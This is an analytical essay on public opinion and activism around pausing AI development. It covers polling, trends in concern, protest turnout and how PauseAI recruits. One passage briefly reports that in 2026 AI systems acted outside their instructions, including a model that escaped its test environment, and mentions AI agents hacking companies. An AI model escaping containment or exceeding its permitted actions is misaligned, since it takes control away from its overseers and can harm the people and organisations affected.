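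However, opponents of a pause can't assume that the China argument would win. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that manages potential risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. But most people would favor caution when it requires no specific sacrifice, and a voter could consider safety testing, or even ordinary good engineering, careful enough.

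The closest test of support for a treaty was a question in the AI Policy Institute survey about working with other countries on shared safety standards. The question included the objection that such agreements could slow American companies while China carried on without restrictions. Overall, 55% supported the proposal and 26% opposed it. Among Republicans, 49% supported it and 33% opposed it. This was the lowest overall support for any of the eight proposals presented with arguments on both sides. The question covered only standards, so support for a treaty to halt development might be lower, but a treaty that bound China would remove the main objection.

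Many of these opinions are also weakly held. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% of adults said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI. Party loyalty can also change people's attitudes. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in that period, which may explain both shifts.

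Few voters have heard politicians they trust argue for or against a pause. If Congress debated one, people would hear about lost investment, competition with China and delays to new medicines, and support could fall quickly. The Existential Risk Observatory found that a single news item can raise support for a pause, and an opponent's argument might lower it as easily. Support could also rise after a frightening accident.

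### Who paid for the polls

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence less than three weeks after its pollster, Bryson Gillette, finished interviewing. The AI Policy Institute designed and published its own survey to inform policymakers. Public Citizen, which collected the Ipsos and 2023 results, is an advocacy group. Organisations like these can influence results without being dishonest, by choosing which policies to compare and which findings to headline. The Future of Life Institute could report strong support for a pause because its pollster had people rate the pause by itself, whereas the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between a pause and standards and could report that they prefer standards.

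News organisations, universities and the non-partisan Pew Research Center ran or commissioned most of the other polls. They too found that most Americans are uneasy about the speed of AI development, so that result does not depend on who paid. But they mostly asked about speed or regulation in general, and all the figures on a halt except those from CBS News come from organisations that work to influence AI policy.

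The pollsters also recruited people differently. The AI Policy Institute used panels that anyone could join, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. AP-NORC and Quinnipiac chose people at random, which usually represents the whole population better. Better sampling might move the institute's results by several points, but it is unlikely to turn 21% into a majority.

All of these pollsters surveyed Americans, whose answers are a poor guide to whether people in Europe or China would accept the worldwide treaty PauseAI wants.

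### Which demands keep their majority

Federal safety rules for advanced AI have majority support in every version of the question. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% for national security testing to 78% for guardrails rather than no regulation. Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, though only 50% of voters under 35 did. Rutgers University found majorities for strict regulation among Democrats (62%) and Republicans (57%). In October 2026, most voters told Reuters and Ipsos they wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

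Slowing down also has majority support wherever pollsters asked about it, although they seldom said how it would be done or what the drawbacks would be. The same is true of making companies wait to build AI smarter than humans. 82% supported that idea when asked whether they agreed or disagreed with it, and 64% chose it from several ways to develop superhuman AI. No pollster has tested it against guardrails, a test the temporary ban failed.

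Most people no longer support a pause on everything more powerful than today's systems when they can choose standards instead. A permanent ban is less popular than a pause presented without alternatives. Only 30% wanted companies never to build superhuman AI, and Stop AI would go further by destroying existing models too. So the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which want to prohibit superintelligence, can probably win public support more easily than PauseAI, which wants to halt the training of the largest general-purpose models. A pollster could check this by asking people to choose between guardrails and a prohibition on superintelligence, after telling half of them that researchers don't yet know how to make such guardrails work.

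The most relevant poll result for a politician depends on which policies are under discussion. If Congress refused to regulate AI at all, a campaigner could reasonably cite the 63% who would prefer a temporary ban. If Congress were close to passing mandatory standards, the 21% would be a better guide to how many likely voters would want it to go further. PauseAI could still build a large movement from a small fraction of that 21% if they cared enough to join.

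## Has concern about AI grown, and did the campaigns cause it?

Americans became more worried about AI between 2025 and 2026, but by then the main Gallup and Pew measures were only about as high as in 2023. Worry about extinction is probably higher than in 2023, because it rose sharply among liberals. Voters still rank AI well below most other issues, though it is climbing. The campaigns may have caused some of the rise in concern, but fears about jobs, schools and data centres fit the evidence better. Ordinary polls cannot separate the effects of these causes.

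### What repeated questions show

A single poll can't show that concern has grown. In September 2026 a majority of Americans saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). That month 73% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very or somewhat concerned about future AI threatening human survival. Measuring a change requires an earlier poll by the same pollster that asked the same question in the same words. In March 2026 YouGov found that 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, but some of them may have been thinking of nuclear weapons, so the result shouldn't be compared with YouGov's earlier ones on AI.

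Comparable figures over several years are rare, as Our World in Data points out. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the longest useful series, from Pew Research Center. Others come from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), YouGov, and the Quinnipiac University Poll's trend tables (2026).

| Pollster | Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
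| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (December 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |

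Concern about AI rose sharply between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys and has hardly changed since. Gallup found that attitudes improved for two years and then became less positive. Even in 2026, 52% of Gallup's respondents said AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% that year but stayed above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

YouGov's question is the only one in the table about extinction. Concern was highest, at 46%, in April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause. It was slightly lower that November, according to YouGov (2023), and MarketingProfs reports a low of 36% a year later. By June 2025 it had risen to 43%, according to YouGov (2025). The June survey had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March survey's margin was similar, the margin for the difference between the two is 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points,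 so the six-point rise since March is only just outside the margin of error.

The wording is ambiguous. People can be concerned about the "possibility" of extinction because they think it likely or because it would be so terrible, so it is hard to know what the 43% means. The ambiguity matters less for the trend, since everyone answered the same question.

Quinnipiac found the largest rise, 11 points, but its series began in April 2025, when Gallup's and YouGov's figures were near their lowest. Some of the rise may therefore be a return to earlier levels. Many of the new pessimists had probably been undecided, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% while the share expecting more good than harm fell by only four points.

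### Who became more worried

Although Pew's average was flat, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% to 55% between 2023 and 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. Gallup found a steeper rise among adults under 30. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

The youngest group included some different people by 2026, because those who were 28 in 2023 had left it and those who were 15 had joined. Part of the change may come from new members who were already wary of AI when they joined.

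The political divide has also widened. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Unless concern fell a long way among moderates, it is now higher overall than in 2023. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks in general very serious.

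If warnings about extinction alone had caused the rise, some conservatives should have become more worried too. Campaigners tried to reach them, and Steve Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence. The pattern looks more like the shift Rutgers University found after the presidency changed hands, when confidence that AI would serve the public interest fell among Democrats and rose among Republicans. But the campaigns could have persuaded people on both sides while loyalty to a president who favours the industry made conservatives less worried.

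### How much AI matters to voters

People can tell a pollster that they are very worried about AI and never think about it when they vote. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked AI as less important than war, unemployment, climate change and mental health.

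AI has since become a more important issue to Americans. Before the 2026 midterm elections, the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen in importance over the previous year more than any other issue it tracked. It still ranked only 29th out of 39 issues, though above guns, climate change and abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. Most of the firm's other questions about AI concerned jobs and profits. For example, nearly four in five people worried that the government had no plan to protect workers.

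AI has not displaced the usual concerns. When Gallup asked Americans in February 2026 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, 29% named government and poor leadership and 20% named immigration, followed by the economy and inflation (*Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem*). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that in late October, after weeks of publicity about extinction, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities for the midterms.

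In a survey of 3,008 voters that Jain describes, those who thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct were only slightly more likely than others to rank AI among their top two issues. Of all the voters, 27% thought extinction was likely, and 25% thought so but did not rank AI in their top two. That leaves 2% who did both, or about 7% of those who expected extinction (2 out of 27). Since 6% of all voters ranked AI in their top two, about 5% of everyone else did (4 out of 73).

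Expecting extinction therefore made little difference to whether AI was a priority. About two-thirds of the voters who made it a priority did not expect extinction, so they must have had some other reason. These proportions are rough because Jain's percentages are rounded and 2% of the sample is only about 60 people.

### Do the dates fit the campaigns?

The evidence that the campaigns raised concern is strongest for 2023. The jump in concern that Pew measured came in the period when the first open letters appeared and Geoffrey Hinton left Google. But ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and within months many people had used a capable chatbot for the first time. Without ChatGPT, the letters would probably have received far less attention. YouGov's figures start after the March letter, so they can't show whether the letter raised concern about extinction.

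If the 2023 warnings did raise concern, much of the effect seems to have faded. YouGov's figure had fallen ten points by the end of 2024. The warnings also seem to have left little lasting interest. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement and the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

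The search evidence is limited because Google Trends reports searches relative to the busiest moment on a chart instead of counting them. The data therefore can't show how many people were interested, and the wave of searches after the August 2025 news of Adam Raine's suicide could make earlier interest look smaller than it was. The data also end in autumn 2025, before most of the events that put AI risk in the headlines.

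Extinction concern rose again between March and June 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out that autumn, so the book can't have caused the rise. Job fears don't explain it well either. YouGov found that 35% of workers were worried about losing their job or hours to AI in June 2025, the same as in July 2023. The share who expected AI to cut jobs in their industry had fallen from 48% in August 2024 to 31%.

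The book, the Statement on Superintelligence and several widely watched videos all came out between Quinnipiac's April 2025 and March 2026 polls. The timing fits, but the audience for any one of them was too small to explain the change directly. The United States has roughly 270 million adults. Suppose that all 10 million views of 80,000 Hours' most popular video came from different American adults, and that it made one in five of them newly pessimistic about AI. Both assumptions are generous. The national figure would rise by

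10 ÷ 270 × 0.2 = 0.7 percentage points,

while Quinnipiac's rose by 11. The same arithmetic means that flat polls don't show that a video failed. A survey of 1,000 people would almost certainly miss a rise of 0.7 points.

The campaigns' message got far more publicity in September 2026, when employees' warnings about extinction filled the news for days and company leaders were calling for a slowdown. But in a Quinnipiac poll published on 30 September, the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives had barely changed since March. People could become afraid of extinction, however, without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse. In the same poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing so on their own.

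The September warnings may have had a clearer effect in Britain, where YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the same week as a series of them. If the warnings did raise concern, a survey that week would have measured it near its peak, and the experience of 2023 suggests that it could fade.

### What else could have worried people

Job fears stayed flat in YouGov's surveys up to June 2025 but have risen since. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The share of workers worried about their own job becoming obsolete fell from 24% in May 2023 to 21% in 2025, then rose to 30% in 2026. Gallup found a similar increase in worry about technology in general, which rose seven points in a year to 27% (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

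Concern about jobs could also explain why young people's attitudes changed most. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. People starting a career have good reason to worry if companies hand junior work to AI. But young people also watch a lot of online video, where several campaigns have spent their money, so the campaigns could also have contributed to the change.

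Data centres have given people a local reason to dislike AI. In early 2026, 49% of Americans opposed new ones in their area and 21% supported them, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). Only 14% expected AI to have a good effect on household utility costs. That survey covers a single point in time, but Pew has evidence of a trend. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports sharp increases, driven by young adults, in the shares of people who expect AI to harm the environment and school education over the next 20 years. Pew's survey of 5,273 adults in October 2026 also found more worry that AI was moving too fast.

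Chatbots' effects on children became a national story in August 2025, well within the period when Quinnipiac found concern about AI rising. The poll didn't track worry about chatbots and suicide, but the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Some parents may have been thinking about cheating and lost skills rather than teenagers confiding in chatbots.

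In the summer of 2026, AI systems acted outside their instructions, including the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment. These incidents came too late to explain the rise in concern that Quinnipiac had measured by March, but they could have contributed to later worry.

Growing use of AI might also increase concern. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But use can't be the whole explanation, because concern fell over the next year and a half while chatbots spread.

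When people describe their worries about AI in their own words, extinction isn't among the most common. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults in March and April 2026 to a broad question about how they felt about AI. They most often mentioned lack of regulation, job losses, and misinformation and deepfakes. A few said that even the people building AI didn't seem to control it, which is close to the campaigners' argument. If extinction campaigns had caused most of the new concern, more people should have raised extinction themselves.

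On balance, concerns about jobs, schools and the environment explain more of the rise than extinction campaigns do, because pollsters can see those worries growing. But the campaigns may have made people gloomier about AI in general. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, extinction headlines slightly increased people's sense that AI could cause present harms. Campaigners may also have influenced the public through other people. An AI company employee who issues a warning may have become worried years earlier by reading campaigners' writing, and a journalist who knows the argument about extinction may report a failed laboratory test that she would otherwise have ignored.

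### How to find out what the campaigns caused

Dates alone can't show whether the campaigns raised concern, because so many things happened at once. A researcher could learn more by interviewing the same people shortly before a major film or book comes out and again afterwards, then comparing how much concern changed among those who saw or read it and those who did not. This could still mislead, because people who were already becoming worried are more likely to see the film or read the book. Paying randomly chosen people to watch or read something would solve that problem. Chmel and colleagues used a version of this method to measure the influence of political video creators.

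Another way to measure a campaign's effect is to run it in some places and not others. Suppose a group advertises in 20 cities chosen at random from 40, and concern rises from 40% to 48% in those cities and from 40% to 46% in the other 20. The campaign added two points, and other events account for the remaining six. Random choice matters because campaigners would otherwise pick places like San Francisco, where concern might be growing fastest anyway.

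Such a study would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, a researcher would need to survey nearly 10,000 people in each set of cities, and more if people in the same city tend to change their minds together. Detecting a five-point difference would require only about 1,600 people in each set.

None of the opinion polls described above follows the same people through a campaign or compares places with and without one. Battiston and colleagues did interview people again after two months, but they were testing the effect of a politician's statement about jobs. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues were still calling for surveys that track people's attitudes over time, along with records of donations and membership. It is unclear whether anyone has since done this for a campaign about extinction.

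Pew may already have some of the data. It draws its respondents from a standing panel, so some of the same people probably answered its surveys in June and October 2026, before and after September's warnings. If both surveys included the same question, Pew could check how many of these people had changed their minds. It would still need to know which of them had heard the warnings.

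## Why do so few worried people join in?

Most people who worry about AI never march or volunteer. Taking part always requires time and effort, but one more protester is very unlikely to change what governments do. Research on earlier movements suggests that people usually join demanding campaigns through someone they know, and very few worried people know an AI campaigner. Protests have grown quickly since 2023, but PauseAI's largest march so far drew at most about 1,000 people.

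### How many people turn up

Only a handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest in May 2023. Its first British protest, held that year outside Google DeepMind's London office, drew only its organiser, Alistair Stewart, and Joseph Miller, who now runs PauseAI UK, according to Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. Two years later the British group had still never attracted 50 people. In February 2026, about 300 people marched through London past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

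PauseAI UK drew its biggest crowd on 21 November 2026, for a march from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. The Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS put the turnout at nearly 1,000 in *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, and Mills (2026) gives about the same figure in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reported "hundreds" of marchers in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, which could mean 500 or 900.

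Irreplaceable, which had launched only in August, organised rallies in 50 cities and college campuses for the American walkout on 20 October. KQED found about two dozen people at the one outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. If every rally had been that size, about 1,200 people would have taken part, or one in 225,000 American adults. Other rallies may have been much bigger, and 20 October was a Tuesday, so many people would have had to miss work or classes to attend.

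A PauseAI rally in Berlin that September was one of the first of its kind in Germany, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026).

These numbers are very small compared with the polls. Britain has roughly 55 million adults. Even if only one in ten of them fears extinction, the November march attracted about one in 5,500 of those people. Marches rarely attract more than a small share of the people who agree with them, but other causes have done far better. Police estimated that about 750,000 people, a little under 2% of British adults, joined the London march against the Iraq War in February 2003.

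Turnout at AI protests seems to depend heavily on something other than the number of worried people, so a lack of worry probably isn't what kept the early protests small. Pew's measure of American concern about AI has hardly moved since 2023, while PauseAI's protests have grown from a handful of people to hundreds. The comparison is loose because the polls are American and the biggest marches were in London.

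### Does attendance double every seven months?

PauseAI UK hopes that a million people will one day march on Westminster, probably after an AI disaster has frightened the country. Earlier in 2026 it reported that attendance at its protests had been doubling about every seven months, though it called the trend very rough. At that rate, attendance would grow from 1,000 to a million after ten doublings, which would take 70 months, until September 2032. The march would then be larger than the police's estimate for the 2003 march against the Iraq War.

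The November march fits the claim fairly well. With a doubling time of seven months, 300 people in February would become

300 × 2^(9/7) ≈ 730

people nine months later, and the reported crowds range from hundreds to nearly 1,000. But the doubling time changes a great deal with small changes in what one counts:

| February 2026 | November 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (everyone on the march) | 1,000 | 5.2 months |
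| 300 (everyone on the march) | 600 (if "hundreds" meant 600) | 9 months |
| 150 (PauseAI's share of the march) | 1,000 | 3.3 months |

The last row is there because PauseAI shared the February march with Pull The Plug, a group that campaigns about the harms AI is already causing, and the two groups brought roughly equal numbers of people. PauseAI UK organised the November event, so the two crowds are not strictly comparable.

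By then Pull The Plug was planning its own march. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to gather outside the BBC on 5 December to protest about misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centres. It asked for regulation and democratic oversight, and did not mention a pause. Hundreds came to the march, which Extinction Rebellion helped to organise, according to Mills. Someone who counted every London march about AI would therefore end with a figure no higher than November's, and might conclude that growth had stopped.

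The early figures are even less useful for finding a trend. The protests were so small that one extra person could double attendance, and rain could halve it. The figures cover only a few marches, each with different organisers, so almost any doubling time between three and nine months is consistent with them.

The news has also affected turnout. Miller told Foot that PauseAI UK had grown steadily for three years, but that this changed within a week in September 2026. Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction and reports of AI agents hacking companies had filled the news, and tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) describes a protest outside Downing Street the same week. The November crowd may owe more to that burst of news than to steady growth. If so, future growth will probably come in jumps, with flat or falling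 attendance in between.

PauseAI UK also has a plan that needs far fewer people. It wants 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about 15 for each member of parliament, to write letters and request meetings whenever parliament deals with AI. Growing from 1,000 volunteers to 10,000 would take just under two years if the number doubled every seven months. But it is not clear that PauseAI UK has 1,000 volunteers to start from, because someone can join a march once and never do anything else.

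### What PauseAI has to work with

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, according to da Rui and Fournes. That is less than the cost of four videos like the ones 80,000 Hours made in 2025. PauseAI has groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people apply to volunteer each month.

PauseAI began on Discord, a chat platform, where volunteers held weekly calls. A leadership group of about 20 people later set its direction, though different members came to each meeting. Since December 2025, a small paid team has run PauseAI, with Maxime Fournes as chief executive. The founder, Joep Meindertsma, is on the board.

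PauseAI's national groups now form a federation. They choose most of their own activities, but they must follow a shared message and code of conduct, and the central team can withdraw their right to use the name. PauseAI designed these rules partly to keep the movement to its original aim as it grows. The French group, the most established, has more than a hundred paying members and its own staff, and it started ten local groups in about half a year.

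In June 2026 da Rui and Fournes warned that PauseAI's money would run out in October. They said it needed $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, and about $3.5 million to hire staff in several countries and pay for advertising. Fournes was more than 80% confident that ten times the money would let PauseAI build a large and effective movement in under two years. The growth in London shows that PauseAI can achieve a lot with little money, but it doesn't show what more money would buy, because much of that growth followed a lot of free publicity.

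PauseAI UK was still organising marches in November, a month after that deadline. We can infer little about the international organisation from this, because the national groups are supposed to raise their own money. The British group costs about £100,000 a year, and PauseAI had planned to stop paying for it at the end of June. The British group's staff must have found new donors, spent less or worked unpaid. It is unclear whether the central team has secured its own budget for 2027.

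Da Rui and Fournes argue that PauseAI has enough willing people but too few organisers, because newcomers arrive faster than it can train them. If they are right, some people who want to join in don't because nobody has found them anything to do. They make this argument in an appeal for funds, and they don't say how many of the 200 monthly applicants are still active a few months later. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether PauseAI lacks organisers or applicants lose interest.

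### Why it can make sense to stay at home

A successful pause would protect everybody, including people who did nothing to bring it about. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, even if all of them would be better off if everyone helped. Economists call this a collective action problem, and Mancur Olson made it famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In its simplest form, a person takes part if

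(*p* × *B*) + *S* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that her taking part makes the difference, *B* is what success would be worth to her, *S* is the satisfaction she gets from taking part, and *C* is the cost.

A Londoner deciding whether to join a march might value her train fare and Saturday afternoon at £50. She might value a pause at £1 million, because she thinks it might save her life and her children's lives. But the chance that her presence decides whether governments agree to a pause is perhaps one in 100 million, so her expected benefit from that chance, *p* × *B*, is one penny. She will go only if she expects about £50 worth of satisfaction from marching.

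So a person can be very frightened of AI and still sensibly stay at home. If her fear doubled, and the value she places on a pause doubled with it, *p* × *B* would rise from one penny to two. This may help explain why videos and articles that make people more worried don't necessarily lead them to protest.

Benjamin Schmidt, who now helps lead PauseAI in Germany, used to reason similarly. As a computer science student more than ten years ago, he thought superintelligence was at least 50 years away. He also assumed nobody would be foolish enough to build a machine they couldn't control, and that if somebody did, other people would deal with it. He later gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign, Walsroder Zeitung reports.

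The result is different for someone who cares about strangers. Suppose the Londoner would pay £1 to protect each of the world's eight billion people. *B* rises to £8 billion and *p* × *B* to £80, which is more than the march costs her, so she should go even if she expects to hate it. An extinction campaign may therefore appeal especially to people who think about their duties this way. PauseAI's German group finds some of its local leaders through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. But such people are rare, and most of the public probably doesn't make this calculation.

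Da Rui and Fournes expect PauseAI to grow faster once people see it as protecting their own interests. They think much of the public now sees extinction risk as a cause taken up on behalf of future generations, and such movements have usually done worse than those whose members fight for themselves. On the figures above, though, self-interest alone is worth only a penny. Workers who strike for higher pay face the same problem, and unions have solved it partly with benefits for members and pressure from colleagues, which affect *S* and *C*.

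Fear of embarrassment may also keep worried people quiet. Fournes compares a worried person to someone choosing a restaurant for a date. Nobody blames him for a bad meal at a busy restaurant, but he gets the blame if the place was empty, even if he had heard it was wonderful. In the same way, people who think their fear of AI is unusual may keep it to themselves, and each person who speaks up makes it a little easier for the next. Polls suggest that the fear isn't unusual, so campaigners might make speaking up less embarrassing by telling people how many others share it.

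Some people also put *p* at zero. They think protest can't work, so worrying more won't lead them to join. Da Rui and Fournes count this fatalism among the main obstacles, and Diffusion also found it in its British focus groups.

For some actions, *p* may be much higher than people think. A PauseAI Australia volunteer, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's post, recalled asking to meet a politician and hearing from a staff member that no constituent had ever raised AI. Another volunteer, in Tasmania, sent one letter to an MP and was offered a meeting. Letters would matter less as more arrived, but few politicians seem to have received many.

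Writing a letter is also easier than marching, though beginners can find it hard. The same Australian volunteer spent about six hours on a first email to a politician and described the first meeting as "woeful". The group now shares sample emails, and an experienced volunteer can join a member's first meeting or go in their place.

PauseAI has made taking part even easier with Activoice, a tool that helps people send their representatives a personalised email in under a minute. Da Rui and Fournes say that politicians pay attention to letters because each writer took the time to find out whom to write to and think about what to say. Activoice does much of that work, so it will bring in more emails, but politicians may take each one less seriously.

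### People join through people they know

Research on earlier movements has mostly found that people join through friends, relatives and colleagues. Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson showed this for a range of religious and political groups in *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980). The Hare Krishna movement was an exception and recruited mainly strangers in public places, probably because its members had cut most of their ties with outsiders.

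The sociologist Doug McAdam found more direct evidence in *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986). He studied Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign that brought mostly white students to Mississippi to help register Black voters. The work was dangerous, and early that summer members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three of the campaigners. McAdam compared 720 people who went with 239 who applied but withdrew. The application form asked applicants to name people who should receive news of their work, so he could see which applicants knew one another.

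Those who went and those who stayed home both believed strongly in the cause. Those who went had more friends among the other participants, belonged to more organisations and had done more civil rights work before. This is a useful parallel for AI because it compares people who already agree, only some of whom act. McAdam couldn't assign friends at random, so people with activist friends may also have been more committed in ways the forms didn't record. Marching through London is also far safer than registering voters in Mississippi in 1964, so friends may matter less for AI protests.

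Friends can also hold a person back. Da Rui and Fournes cite later work by McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen, and conclude that joining depends on the balance between people who encourage someone to join and people who discourage them. A worried lawyer whose colleagues find the subject embarrassing may stay quiet even if one friend is an activist.

A single invitation may not be enough. Damon Centola argues in *How Behavior Spreads* (2018) that people can pick up news from one casual contact, but usually take up demanding or unfamiliar behaviour only after several contacts have done so. In one of his experiments, people joined an online health network, where each was assigned the same number of contacts and received a message whenever one of them registered for a health forum. About 54% of people registered in networks where their contacts were also linked to one another, so that they tended to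 get several messages, compared with about 38% in networks with random links.

The experiment is indirect evidence about protest, because registering for a free forum takes very little effort and the contacts were strangers. If the same thing happens with marches, PauseAI would do better to recruit ten people in one town, workplace or church than ten who live far apart, because people in one place can encourage one another and each other's friends.

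This research helps to explain why turnout is so low. Suppose Britain has 1,000 active AI campaigners and each knows 150 people, with no overlap. Together they would know 150,000 people, fewer than one in 300 British adults. The true share is lower, because campaigners are concentrated in London and know many of the same people. So almost no one who worries about AI has had a friend ask them to do something about it.

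PauseAI plans to grow mainly through personal recruitment. Organisers train new organisers, who train others. When somebody wants to start a group in a German city, a full-time volunteer travels there, hands out leaflets with them and helps plan the first event. The new group then joins a monthly call with the other groups. About 80 people from 15 countries attended a training conference in Brussels in February 2026, and within weeks some of them had founded PauseAI Belgium.

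The method is slow and depends on a few people. Da Rui and Fournes say early groups sometimes collapsed because one or two main volunteers became busy or moved away. PauseAI has spread to more countries since adopting the method, but AI was constantly in the news during that time. Nobody has compared cities where PauseAI trained organisers with similar cities where it didn't.

Another method is to recruit groups that already exist, as Pull The Plug does. On the sign-up page for its December march, people could choose a bloc to march with, such as climate, trade union, student or LGBTQ+. Someone who would feel out of place at an AI protest might go with her union branch. Irreplaceable's partnership with National Nurses United has the same advantage. A single-issue group like PauseAI can't do this as easily, because unions and climate groups have other demands and may not want a pause. One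 director estimates that even among the people who join PauseAI Australia, about half are much less interested in extinction than in other worries about AI.

### Do online supporters become activists?

The surge of September 2026 shows that people will take a small step without a friend's encouragement. Tens of thousands signed up to PauseAI's campaign after seeing the news, but far fewer went on to march. Even if only 20,000 signed up and all 1,000 people on the November march were among them, just one in 20 of those who signed up marched. The real share must be lower, because some marchers had joined earlier. Many who signed up probably lived too far from London, so the share who could easily have reached the march but didn't go is unknown.

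In campaigns for other causes, an even smaller share of supporters has gone on to act. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) uses records of all 1.2 million people who had joined a Save Darfur page on Facebook, part of a campaign against mass killing in western Sudan. More than 99% of them never donated through the page, and about 72% recruited nobody else. If PauseAI's new supporters donated at the same rate, 20,000 of them would include about 50 donors.

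That comparison is probably too pessimistic for PauseAI. Joining the Facebook page took one click, and some members may have donated to Darfur charities or marched without Facebook recording it. Members thousands of miles from Sudan could also do little through the page beyond donating and inviting friends, whereas PauseAI can ask its supporters to write to their own MPs. Still, a campaign that counts followers or signatures as activists will greatly overestimate its strength.

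A small public gesture may even make people less likely to help later. In *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), Kristofferson, White and Peloza describe several experiments on token support, meaning gestures that take little effort or money. In one, shortly before Canada's day of remembrance for its war dead, they gave some passers-by a poppy to wear and others a poppy in an envelope. When they then asked for donations, people given the envelope gave more. The researchers suggest that a public gesture satisfies the wish to look good, while a private one makes people think about what they value. The difference disappeared when people felt the cause matched their own values.

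AI campaigns rely heavily on public gestures, such as sharing a meme or signing an open letter. On this evidence, such gestures do little harm among committed supporters, but they could make people who are only mildly interested less willing to help further. A campaign could ask newcomers to email their MP first and post about it afterwards. Nobody appears to have tested whether the order matters for AI campaigns.

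No one appears to have measured how many online followers of an AI campaign become volunteers, either. PauseAI had no way of counting participants until early 2026, when it used Activoice in a campaign around an AI summit in India. Twelve national groups took part, and their supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries. A few supporters may have sent many of those emails, so the total doesn't show how many people participated. PauseAI is now setting up a database to record its contacts and their responses. If it also recorded how each person first heard of the group, PauseAI could compare how many people who came from a video and how many who came with a friend were still active six months later.

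For now, campaigners have to rely on experience. PauseAI UK has found that people sign up more readily for a talk or conference than for a protest, so it holds the two close together and invites people who attend one to come to the other. Its local groups repeat the same introductory talk for different audiences, arrange meetings with MPs and organise transport to marches. Da Rui and Fournes say that people stay when they have a clearly defined job, and leave when they hear about a frightening problem at a meeting but are given nothing to do about it.

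## Can campaigning for a pause backfire?

There is little evidence so far that campaigning for a pause has done serious harm, though some of what critics predicted has happened. Americans' worry about AI now differs by party, many recruits care more about other AI issues than about extinction, and an attack and a threat by individuals have brought peaceful groups hostile attention. It is unclear how much the campaigns contributed to any of this. Other objections are mostly untested, including the claims that warnings advertise AI, that asking for a pause makes milder rules harder to win, and that a pause in one country would give another country the lead.

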